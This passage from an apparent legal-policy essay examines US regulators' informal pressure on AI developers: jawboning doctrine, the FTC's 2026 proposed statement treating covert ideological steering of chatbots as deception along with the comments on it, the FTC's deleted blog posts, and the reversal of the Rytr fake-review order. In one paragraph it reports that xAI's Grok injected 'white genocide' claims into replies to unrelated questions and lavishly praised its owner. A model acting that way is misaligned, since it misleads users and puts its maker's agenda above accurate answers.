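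To get an injunction, the users had to show a substantial risk that government officials would soon cause them further harm and that a court order would prevent it. National Review says the difficulty was that the users objected to what officials might say to the platforms, but the platforms themselves removed the posts. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives the example of a user named Hines, whose posts Facebook had removed. Facebook had its own moderation policies, so it was hard to tell whether officials had caused the removals, and even harder to believe that Facebook would moderate posts differently if a judge told officials to stop talking to it.

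Users of AI products would face the same problem. If a teenager had sued over the loss of open-ended chat on Character.AI, claiming that regulators had forced the change, a court would probably have declined to hear the case. The company was under several pressures at once, which also keeps researchers from isolating the regulators' effect.

The NRA was in a stronger position because it alleged a specific bargain between a regulator and an insurer. But in 2025 the appeals court ruled that Vullo, the regulator, was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer that received a threatening letter about its own model would not have to trace the harm through anyone else. If the letter came from a federal agency, the developer would be better off suing directly under the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the soundboard association's speech claims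 along with its other claims because the association had brought the speech claims only under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Bambauer's case against jawboning

In *Against Jawboning*, law professor Derek Bambauer looks for a principle that does not depend on judging an official's tone. He uses "jawboning" to mean informal enforcement, such as threats, at the edge of an official's authority or outside it. He argues that officials use it widely against internet companies, which are structurally vulnerable to it. He sorts the pressure by how much compulsion officials apply and how clearly the law authorises them. He finds jawboning troubling both under constitutional principles and as a way of governing.

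He concludes that informal pressure is less legitimate the more tightly deeper limits, such as the First Amendment, restrict the government's power over the subject. An informal request does little harm when the government could regulate directly, but a quiet threat lets officials do what the Constitution would forbid them to order openly. He suggests legal limits, reputational consequences for officials who use such pressure, more transparency, and a general understanding that the practice is illegitimate.

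By Bambauer's standard, Atleson's post is hardly jawboning, because the FTC has clear authority over false advertising and the Constitution barely restricts that authority. The attorneys general have clear authority over dangerous products but much less over how a company divides its internal decisions, so their demand about those decisions is close to the limit Bambauer describes. Pressure on a model's political opinions would be the worst case. Bambauer's standard gives a reason to worry about threats on some subjects more than others, which Brito's rule-of-law objection to threats in general does not.

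Álvarez Ugarte objects that Bambauer builds disapproval into his definition, which makes it harder to study how officials and companies ordinarily talk to each other. A bigger problem for AI is that Bambauer's standard works best where the limits on government are already known. Until courts decide how much protection a model's output has, officials and developers can each claim that the standard favours them. The standard is still useful as a warning to officials, who should be most careful with informal pressure where they doubt they could win in court.

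### Reading Section 5 without deference

Under *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 case, when a statute was ambiguous, courts had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress may still leave a question to an agency's discretion.

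Staff posts were never entitled to such deference. Courts already gave informal agency opinions only as much weight as their reasoning deserved, so a judge in 2023 would have been as free to disagree with Atleson as a judge is now. The FTC's position on deception is also fairly secure, because courts have applied its three-part test for decades and the justices said they were not reopening earlier decisions.

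The FTC's claim to deference is less secure for unfairness. The Eleventh Circuit, citing a 1986 Supreme Court decision, gave "some deference" to the agency's informed judgment that a practice is unfair. The FTC can argue that this deference survives *Loper Bright* because Congress deliberately left the meaning of "unfair" to the Commission in 1914. But Congress has since taken back some of that discretion. In 1978 the FTC tried to use unfairness to ban all advertising directed to children. Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days, and barred it from using unfairness to make rules on children's advertising. In 1980 the commissioners adopted a narrower test of consumer injury, which Congress later wrote into the statute. The test weighs harms against benefits, and a judge can apply it without deferring to the FTC.

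*Loper Bright* matters most for warnings based on new theories of unfairness, such as the idea that a chatbot's friendliness exploits its users' trust. A company that receives such a warning can now assume the FTC is less likely to win in court, which reduces its expected loss from ignoring the warning. The ruling does not reduce the expected loss for a company that has invented an accuracy figure.

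The decision also weakens the companies' argument that they could not have known what the FTC wanted. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit reserved the stricter standard of notice for cases in which courts defer to an agency's interpretation. If judges now interpret Section 5 themselves, a developer is seldom entitled to more than notice of what the statute means.

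## When a warning concerns what an AI system says

The FTC could check Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy because a tester can know which texts a machine wrote. No similar test can settle which president did the most for civil rights. A regulator that objects to a chatbot's answer to that question is judging an opinion, even if it cites the same consumer-protection law used to challenge an advertised accuracy figure.

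In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to complain that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that this might mislead consumers and demanded internal records on how the companies shape their chatbots' answers. Bailey was relying on a conservative website's test of six chatbots, in which Microsoft's Copilot had declined to rank anyone.

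A general promise to be helpful or accurate gives a buyer little information about which opinions a chatbot will express, so Bailey would have had trouble proving deception. But answering a demand for records costs a company money, even if the theory behind the demand is weak. If Bailey had punished the companies for the rankings, they could have invoked *Vullo*, the 2024 decision on officials who use threats to suppress speech. It is not publicly known whether any of the four changed its chatbot because of the letters.

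### The president's instruction

A year later, on the president's orders, the FTC proposed a more developed version of the same idea. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the agency to issue a policy statement explaining how the FTC Act applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful" outputs.

In March, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) urged the FTC to take public comments before issuing its policy statement. Its letter quoted FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's own criticism of agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July 2026 after a 2-0 vote and asked for public comments by 31 July. BCLP called the request a "curious step" for such a document. Ferguson said the comments would help the agency form a policy that advances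 Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

### The FTC's argument

The agency called its draft a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Two law firms' notes set out its reasoning: Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) quotes the main passages, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* follows them page by page. The argument runs as follows:

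1. AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC cites OpenAI on making AI "more useful and reliable", Anthropic on Claude being "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI on Grok being "truth-seeking".
2. Users therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. They have "no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort what they read.
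3. A company that steers its system "toward unexpected objectives", and away from those its users set or reasonably expect, is likely to deceive them. Its motive makes no difference.
4. Complying with a state law, such as Colorado's on AI, is therefore no excuse. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, and federal law displaces it.
5. A company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing, clearly and persistently, that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for.

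The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. The warning excludes hallucinations, which are errors caused by a model's technical limits. The agency took no position on whether steering answers in this way is also unfair.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI work largely concerned claims about what AI products can do. In the proposed statement, the FTC also derives a promise of accuracy from the "inherent value proposition" of AI as a tool for solving problems. Under that reasoning, a developer that never advertised its chatbot as accurate could still be deceiving people.

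### What a slogan promises

In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) respond to the first step by arguing that the quoted phrases are puffery, meaning boasts that buyers do not take literally and nobody can measure. They cite a 2020 appeals court decision against PragerU, a conservative video publisher that had accused YouTube of false advertising. The court held that statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were too vague to be false. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised readers impartiality, without "bias of any kind". The FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods, but not over whether their articles were fair.

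Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, makes a narrower objection in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He accepts that an AI company can deceive people by secretly designing its product for a purpose they do not expect, but he objects that the FTC combined different companies' taglines into one promise by the whole industry. The agency's own 1983 statement on deception requires outside evidence, such as surveys, when an implied claim is not evident from the advertisement. Sayyed wants the FTC to gather that evidence for each company separately.

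In 2004 the FTC refused a request from the campaign group MoveOn.org to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The chairman, Timothy Muris, a Republican, said he knew of no case in which the agency had investigated a news organisation's slogan, and that he could not assess the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". The agency has since moved away from his position. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that in February 2026 the FTC warned Apple News that its choice of stories might deceive users.

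The FTC can challenge an advertisement for a publication without judging the publication itself, as a case that Szóka and colleagues describe shows. The agency sued Agora Financial over a book that promised to reverse diabetes. In 2020 a federal judge in Maryland declined to decide whether the book's medical advice was sound, but found that the FTC could challenge two claims in the advertising. The advertising said that the method had nothing to do with diet, although part of it was about diet, and that science had proven it to work in 28 days, although nobody had tested it.

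The FTC could do the same with a chatbot. If a developer advertised that it gave its model no political instructions, but its own documents contained some, the agency could prove deception without deciding whether any of the model's answers were true. The Free Press (2026) comment similarly contrasts the FTC's earlier cases about specific product claims with the broader theory in the proposal.

### What users expect

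For the second step, the FTC relied mainly on a *Forbes* column about research by Anthropic, from which it concluded that users accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The underlying figure was that 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. Szóka and colleagues reply that the rest may have been busy or lazy. Sayyed adds that relying on an answer is different from believing something about how the company trained the model. People who trust a chatbot may also expect it to weigh accuracy against safety, legality and tone, and the FTC itself concedes that pursuing several objectives at once often matches what users expect.

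Opponents' claims about consumers were no better supported. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey state law and not to discriminate. It cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows which rules people want, not what they assume about the products they already use.

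A survey could settle this for a particular company. Researchers would show people its marketing, ask what they thought the company had trained the model to do, then tell them the truth and ask whether they would still use the model. The answers would show whether the marketing misled people and whether that mattered to them. Sayyed suggests that the FTC could use its 6(b) power to collect evidence on what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether any hidden steering occurs. The FTC's main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is a Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

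### Accurate compared with what

To say that a company has distorted a model's answers, the FTC needs some idea of what the undistorted answers would be. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that a language model has no original state to compare against. A model first learns statistical patterns from a huge collection of text, after which it is often too erratic for most practical tasks. In post-training, developers then teach it to answer questions and take turns in a conversation, often by having people choose between possible answers. Both stages involve human choices about what to include and what to reward. The groups conclude that accuracy is easy to define for a tool that classifies medical scans, harder for one that rates job applications, and incoherent as a measure of a chatbot's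 behaviour as a whole.

They are right about a chatbot as a whole, but the FTC does not need such a measure for every case. If a company trained its model to give a false unemployment figure because the true one embarrassed a politician it favoured, it would mislead users however it had built the rest of the model. Contested questions are harder, and the agency offers little guidance on them. It admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and adds only that forcing a model to put one ideological objective above everything else would cross that line.

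Sayyed would limit the theory to things that investigators can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it claimed to use. Arnold & Porter predicted in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that the industry would complain that the FTC had not clearly defined terms such as "accuracy", "objectivity" and "best output".

### Is correcting bias a distortion?

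The FTC also argues that a law against discriminatory results can force a developer to make accurate outputs less accurate. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, answers that correcting bias often improves accuracy. In its example, a LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the agency of treating any attempt to remove bias as ideological.

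A correction can make a system more or less accurate. As an invented example of lost accuracy, suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 of the As and 40 of the Bs could do it well. A perfect screening tool would pick exactly those 100 people. If its developer then made it pick 50 from each group, it would reject ten capable As and accept ten unsuitable Bs. Those 20 mistakes in 200 decisions would lower its accuracy from 100% to 90%.

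If the tool had learned from the employer's past decisions and overlooked half of the capable Bs, it would pick 60 As and 20 Bs, which is also 20 mistakes and 90% accuracy. A bias test would flag the gap between the groups. Fixing the fault would raise accuracy to 100%, though the tool would still pick more As than Bs.

The FTC's concern is justified for the first tool but not for the second, and a developer cannot tell which kind of tool it has without testing. Discrimination law also does not generally require the adjustment to the first tool, because an employer can defend a selection method that produces unequal results if the method is relevant to the job. A developer that tested less for fear of the FTC might therefore end up with a less accurate product.

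### Exemptions and favourites

All the FTC's examples of ideological steering lean left, including "equity" and the avoidance of unequal effects on different groups. A footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed thinks the exemptions may be good policy, but he cannot derive them from the law of deception, because a user who runs into an undisclosed safety refusal has also failed to get what she asked for. He says the FTC should apply the same rule to every hidden objective or show that consumers expect some and not others.

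The Cato Institute cites Anthropic's Fable 5, a model that the Trump administration blocked over safety concerns. Anthropic re-released it with stronger filters, which send questions on certain dangerous topics to less capable models. Cato argues that the proposal would treat this as deceptive because users would get worse answers than they expected. The cybersecurity exemption probably covers some of those filters, and Anthropic could disclose the rest. But it would be odd for one part of the government to demand a safeguard that another part might treat as deception.

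Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the FTC would enforce the policy according to companies' politics. They list occasions when xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, or lavishly praised the company's owner, Elon Musk, and say the FTC took no action. By contrast, Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The FTC had included xAI in its 2025 study of companion chatbots, but the study concerned children's safety. Grok would be a good test of the agency's neutrality because its replies fit the FTC's theory at least as well as the agency's own examples do.

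### Speech or conduct

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case on how social networks select users' posts, the Supreme Court wrote that government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC would be doing this if it enforced a promise of objectivity, because it would have to decide what is objective. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine a federal agency telling newspapers to either stop putting an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy or print a disclaimer. They add that a later FTC could use the same power against answers it disliked on climate change or vaccines.

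Sayyed notes that the justices in *Moody* did not decide whether training a model counts as protected editorial judgment, and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, treated the use of language models to make such choices as an open question. Unlike newspapers, AI systems also answer individual users' medical questions. The FTC has a stronger case when a false answer could harm someone's finances or health than when the question is about politics, but most of its examples are political.

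The ACLU draws the most useful distinction in the comments, between AI systems that produce speech and those that make decisions. Developers who choose a chatbot's tone, sources and limits are making editorial choices, as a social network does. A tool that rejects job applicants or sets credit terms is part of a business decision, which the government may regulate. Discrimination in such decisions is illegal conduct. On this view, the FTC's approach is backwards, because it would control what chatbots say while objecting to state rules on AI decisions.

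Disclosure, the FTC's suggested way to comply, raises a separate constitutional problem. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let government require advertisers to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. In 2018 it refused to extend that to statements on contested subjects such as abortion. A company could comfortably disclose that it trains its model not to rank politicians. A rule requiring the company to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be much harder to defend, since the company probably believes its choices improve its answers.

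Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF propose that developers publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. These instructions already exist, so developers would not have to write anything new. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. But a company can also steer a model during training, and publishing the prompt would not reveal that.

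### Overriding Colorado

Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The FTC claims that Colorado's AI law conflicts with federal law, but commenters objected both to its description of the Colorado law and to the claim that a policy statement could override it.

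PPC Land reports that Colorado repealed its original statute in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had challenged it in court. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns", partly because developers can be liable for discrimination that results from customers' use of their products. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF describe a narrower law. It covers tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes AI not intended for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify consumers. Developers are liable only for uses that they intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Most of the FTC's argument is about how a general chatbot answers a question about history, and very little of this law concerns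 that.

The FTC's fifth step undermines its claim of a conflict. Sayyed points out that if a clear disclosure prevents deception, a developer can adjust its product to satisfy Colorado, tell customers it has done so, and obey both laws. Steptoe, writing for companies that will have to comply, describes the same route. The penalties also favour following Colorado's law, which carries up to $20,000 per violation, while the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender.

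Even if there were a conflict, a policy statement could not settle the matter, because courts decide whether federal law displaces state law. The only preemption case the FTC cited concerned natural-gas pipelines, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over that industry. Section 5 gives the FTC no such control over AI. The three groups also cite the Comcast case, which the Federal Communications Commission lost. The judges in that case wrote that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy".

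The White House seems to have understood that an FTC statement could not override state AI laws, because the same executive order separately asked for draft legislation to do so. EPIC points out that Congress had already rejected attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and thinks the proposal's real purpose is to frighten companies out of following state law. The proposal could do that even if it would not survive in court, though a well-advised company would notice that disclosure costs less than violating Colorado's law.

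### Support, reactions and status

Most of the organisations discussed here sent their comments on 30 or 31 July, and criticism came from across the political spectrum. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Washington Legal Foundation made the same request in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026), where one of its lawyers objected to a "Federal Truth Commission". The critics disagree about what states should do. The Cato Institute thinks Colorado's law itself violates free speech. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws. Both institutes still oppose letting the agency judge what models say.

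Sayyed endorsed the proposal's points that AI has no exemption from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant and that companies cannot hide disclosures in fine print. He also wanted the FTC to expand its exclusion of hallucinations. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, calls the proposal an important step. FDD also asked the agency to cover foreign propaganda. It had found that American models over-represent state-aligned media on international conflicts, partly because those outlets publish a great deal and have no paywalls.

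FDD wants chatbots to label answers that rely heavily on sources controlled by adversary governments. Investigators could check such a label without deciding whether the answer was true, so this requirement is more workable than a general test of ideology. Somebody would still have to decide which governments count as adversaries, and FDD's examples of countries that try to shape models' answers include Turkey, a NATO ally.

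Law firms responded with the same kind of advice they had given after Atleson's posts. BCLP advised clients to review their AI tools and disclosures, and Steptoe suggested checking whether public statements about accuracy match what a model's designers aimed for. It is not publicly known whether any developer has changed a model or its marketing because of the proposal. A change in a model's political answers would be hard to attribute to the proposal, because companies that sell to the government have a stronger reason to make one. A procurement rule proposed in June 2026 would require them to supply a "neutral, nonpartisan tool".

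Meta announced looser rules on hateful posts in January 2025, and the FTC opened its inquiry, asking the public for complaints about censorship, the following month. The FTC's request therefore cannot have prompted the change, although Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the change came after the request and offer it as evidence that this kind of pressure works. Meta may still have been anticipating the new administration's wishes.

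The FTC does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. In April a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the original statute, or any law amending it, until the state finished making rules and the court ruled on xAI's challenge. Developers therefore do not yet know whether the FTC will adopt its theory or when Colorado can enforce the law that prompted the theory.

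## What happened when warnings were withdrawn

In 2025 the FTC, under new chairman Andrew Ferguson, deleted Atleson's warnings along with hundreds of other posts and released an AI company from a binding order. Both steps suggested a more lenient approach to AI, but only the release changed anyone's legal duties.

### Four kinds of reversal

An agency can delete a statement from its website, formally rescind it, set aside an order, or leave its documents in place but stop bringing cases.

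| Reversal | Effect on the law | Effect on a company that relied on the old position |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a statement | None | It loses the text but no legal right, and has to guess the reason |
| Rescinding a statement | The statute stays the same, but the agency's stated reading of it changes | It learns that the old advice no longer holds, and may get time to adjust |
| Setting aside an order | The named company's duties under the order end | Rivals that gave up the same conduct get nothing back |
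| Ceasing to enforce | None | It may lose sales to rivals that break the law, though a state or a later administration can still sue them |

Deleting a staff post does not change Section 5, because the post never added anything to it. A seller that had followed Atleson's advice on evidence had the same duty to be honest with its customers after the deletion. It also lost no legal defence, since staff advice does not bind the commissioners.

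Judges may treat agency guidance as notice to a company, as they did in *Wyndham*, so deleting guidance can affect the evidence in a case. The FTC could still prove that it published Atleson's post in 2023, but a company founded in 2026 could answer that the advice was no longer on the agency's website when the company wrote its advertisements.

Formal rescission is more useful to companies than an unannounced drop in enforcement because the agency tells them what has changed. When FTC staff revoked their advice on soundboard calls in 2016, the industry disliked the new position but knew what it was and had six months to comply. Without an announcement, a company can only infer the agency's position from the lack of cases, and it may later be sued over what it did in the meantime.

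### The deleted posts

In March 2025 WIRED reported that the FTC had removed more than 300 posts from its business blog. According to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*, the blog then had no posts dated between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025. That gap covers Atleson's posts on exaggerated claims and misplaced trust, and the July 2023 post on AI detectors. A current or former FTC official told WIRED anonymously that the new leadership was trying to erase the agency's message to industry about what it expected.

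WIRED reported in October that three more posts had been removed. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* lists them: "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" and "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", which disappeared in August, and "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", which disappeared in September. In the post on consumer harm, staff mentioned commercial surveillance, fraud, impersonation and illegal discrimination, and urged companies to act "before their tools become a future FTC case study".

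The post on open weights, in which Khan's staff had argued for models whose trained parameters anyone can inspect, was an odd one to remove. The White House had encouraged such models in its AI Action Plan in July, as Gizmodo points out, so it is very unlikely that the deletion meant the government had turned against them.

The FTC gave no reason for the removals, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. Gizmodo asked for one and received an automatic reply about the government shutdown.

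An unnamed FTC source told WIRED that the deletions cast serious doubt on the agency's compliance with two laws, the Open Government Data Act and the Federal Records Act. The Federal Records Act requires agency heads to preserve records of their policies and decisions. In a letter about an earlier dispute over FTC records, the Senate Commerce Committee explained that an agency must decide how long each type of record is valuable, and must ask for authority before destroying it or sending it to the National Archives. Taking down a web page is therefore not automatically illegal. It depends on whether the FTC kept copies and followed its schedule for keeping records. According to Gizmodo's account of WIRED's March report, the posts were removed without any effort to preserve them, which would be the more serious breach.

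Under President Biden, the FTC had left older guidance it disagreed with online and added warning labels to it. Readers could see both what the agency used to think and that it had changed its mind, which they can't learn from an error page.

The FTC also continued to act on subjects covered by the posts it had deleted, so companies could not safely treat a deletion as permission. In April 2025, a month after deleting its post on AI detectors, the agency announced a case against Workado over the advertised accuracy of a detector. In September, weeks after deleting its post on consumer harm, it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children from chatbots that behave like friends.

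Small sellers who want to obey the law but do not know it are most likely to feel the loss of the posts, since large companies have summaries from their law firms. Ferguson's FTC removed Atleson's February 2023 post along with the more adventurous material, though it went on enforcing nearly all the advice in that post.

### The review of old orders

Trump signed an executive order on 23 January 2025 calling for an AI action plan, which the White House published on 23 July. Under the plan, the FTC was to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). It was also to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

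The FTC can cancel its own orders, but it must ask a judge to lift a court injunction. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) counted more than a dozen orders, decrees and injunctions. Open investigations also mattered, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft stood to gain from a more restrained agency.

Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, noted that Trump had been challenging that independence, including by claiming the power to fire commissioners at will. Like a speech, an instruction in a White House plan does not legally bind companies, but commissioners have a strong reason to follow it if the president can fire them.

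### What Rytr sold

The FTC made its first reversal under this review in the case of Rytr, the writing assistant from Khan's 2024 sweep. Rytr offered 43 tools for drafting text such as emails, blog posts and advertisements. Subscribers could generate unlimited text with any of them for $29 a month. The company earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023.

The tools had included "Testimonial & Review" since April 2021. A user typed in a few words, chose a tone and a level of creativity, and received up to three drafts. The FTC's *Complaint* gives the example of a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool wrote that the reviewer's dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

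The agency's best evidence came from Rytr's own records, which showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced more than 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or over 1,200 a day.

The FTC charged Rytr on two theories. The first was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a doctrine that makes a supplier liable for deception its customers carry out. The second was unfairness, because the FTC said the tool would flood the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use.

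Rytr, which had already stopped offering the tool, settled and paid nothing. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the order banned it from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews, and would last 20 years. The vote was 3-2, with the two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissenting.

### The case against the order

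Ferguson's main objection was legal. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court decision about a clothing maker that put false wool labels on garments for shops to sell. His argument ran as follows:

1. The FTC has traditionally used the doctrine against suppliers of inherently deceptive goods, such as mislabelled art, or of things with no use except breaking the law, such as boards made for illegal lotteries. It has also used it against people who write false sales material for others to repeat.
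2. Rytr made no false statement, and its tool could help an honest customer write an honest review.
3. If a possible illegal use were enough, then the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law as well.
4. Where a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, the FTC must therefore show at least that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive.
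5. The complaint did not identify a single published review, let alone a false one that Rytr knew about.

For the fourth step, he relied partly on a 1963 case in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a firm, learned that the firm was using it to cheat buyers, and did nothing. He could also point out that the FTC had dropped a similar provision from its impersonation rule after commenters complained that it would punish unwitting suppliers. The agency then proposed a version that required knowledge. Khan's example for that proposal was a developer whose tool made fake videos of tax officials and who knew or should have known that scammers would use it.

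Ferguson added that nobody yet understood how far generative AI would go, and that this was a reason for the agency "to stay our hand". He also thought the case endangered free speech because the FTC was punishing a company for a product that helps people write.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued on the question of unfairness that the harm was speculative and that her colleagues had ignored the benefits. For example, a dog owner who reads a draft about shedding might remember that her own dog now sheds more, and write a better review. Holyoak also worried that companies outside the case, which watch settlements, "may alter how they act" for fear of being next. Any warning could have the same effect. SIIA (2024), the main trade association for the software and information industry, predicted a chilling effect on the entire AI industry, since a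 customer could produce a fake review just as easily with Rytr's email tool.

### The case for it

Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products, replied that neither dissent addressed the harm from fake reviews. It cited research linking better Yelp ratings to 5 to 9% more revenue for restaurants, and Amazon's claim to have detected over 250 million fake reviews in 2023. Its best argument was the precedent of Qchex, a company that let customers print cheques on any bank account number without checking that the account was theirs. Although cheque-writing software has an obvious lawful use, the FTC won in court on unfairness because Qchex had not taken reasonable precautions against foreseeable fraud.

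Consumer Reports read Section 5 as requiring only precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, with more required when a product's design invites abuse. It did not want companies held responsible for every misuse. This is a good reply to the comparison with pencils, because Rytr could have capped the number of reviews per customer, while a pencil maker has no cheap way to stop forgers.

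The dissenters were right about the complaint, but the facts were worse for Rytr than they acknowledged. No one could honestly review 1,200 replica handbags and watches a day, so Holyoak's description of the tool as a drafting aid does not fit its heaviest users. The FTC could have searched online for the reviews, some of which concerned garage-door companies in named cities, and asked whether anyone at Rytr had noticed the heaviest users' accounts. With that evidence, it might have had a case that satisfied Ferguson's own test. The order was also a poor remedy, because it banned a dedicated review tool even for honest customers and did not require Rytr to do anything about mass production with its other tools.

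### Setting the order aside

The FTC made its 20-year order against Rytr final on 16 December 2024 and cancelled it on 22 December 2025, when Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only commissioners in office. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they explained that the Commission may reopen an order if facts or law have changed or if the public interest requires it, and they relied on the public interest. The FTC must normally tell the company what it proposes and allow thirty days for an answer, but Rytr agreed to the change and waived that step. According to *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), a note by the law firm Mintz, the FTC rarely reopens a consent order unless the company has asked.

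The two commissioners largely adopted the 2024 dissents. They found that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, and that an order correcting no violation could not benefit consumers and therefore unduly burdened innovation. Alston & Bird reports that Chris Mufarrige, the consumer protection director, said condemning a technology because somebody might misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty".

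The commissioners left the White House's phrase about undue burdens almost undefined. Because they decided there was no violation, they did not have to weigh innovation against anything. It is unclear how they would treat an order against a company that had broken the law but found compliance expensive. They said that companies that deceive people about their AI should be held accountable, and gave the DoNotPay order as an example.

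Rytr's product had not changed when the FTC lifted its order against the company. The commissioners read the same complaint and reached the opposite conclusion, and a future majority could return to the old theory just as quickly. The decision released only Rytr. A competitor that had closed its own review generator out of caution was never under the order, and got only a hint that the FTC would now leave it alone. The FTC's 2024 rule against fake reviews still applied to businesses that post them.

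### What lasted

The ban on exaggerated AI claims changed little under the new leadership, and the FTC continued to bring such cases. DiResta calls this a "dual approach", with less enforcement against what AI tools can do and continued enforcement against lies about them. The FTC also finished some of Khan's cases. In one of them, FBA Machine's owner accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because he could not pay.

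The idea behind the older warnings, that existing law covers AI, also survived. In April 2023, Khan and the heads of three other federal bodies, responsible for civil rights, fair employment and consumer finance, declared in a joint statement that existing laws apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Ferguson expressed the same principle in his Rytr dissent, writing that the law should treat someone who lies with generative AI no differently from someone who uses "quill and parchment". Discrimination law also binds employers and lenders that let software make decisions, whether or not an agency keeps guidance saying so online.

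SIIA cited the joint statement against the FTC, which had helped write it. The association argued that if existing law applies to AI as it does to everything else, the FTC should stick to ordinary fraud cases and not stretch its theories to reach Rytr. Companies can quote even an informal statement when an agency seems to depart from it.

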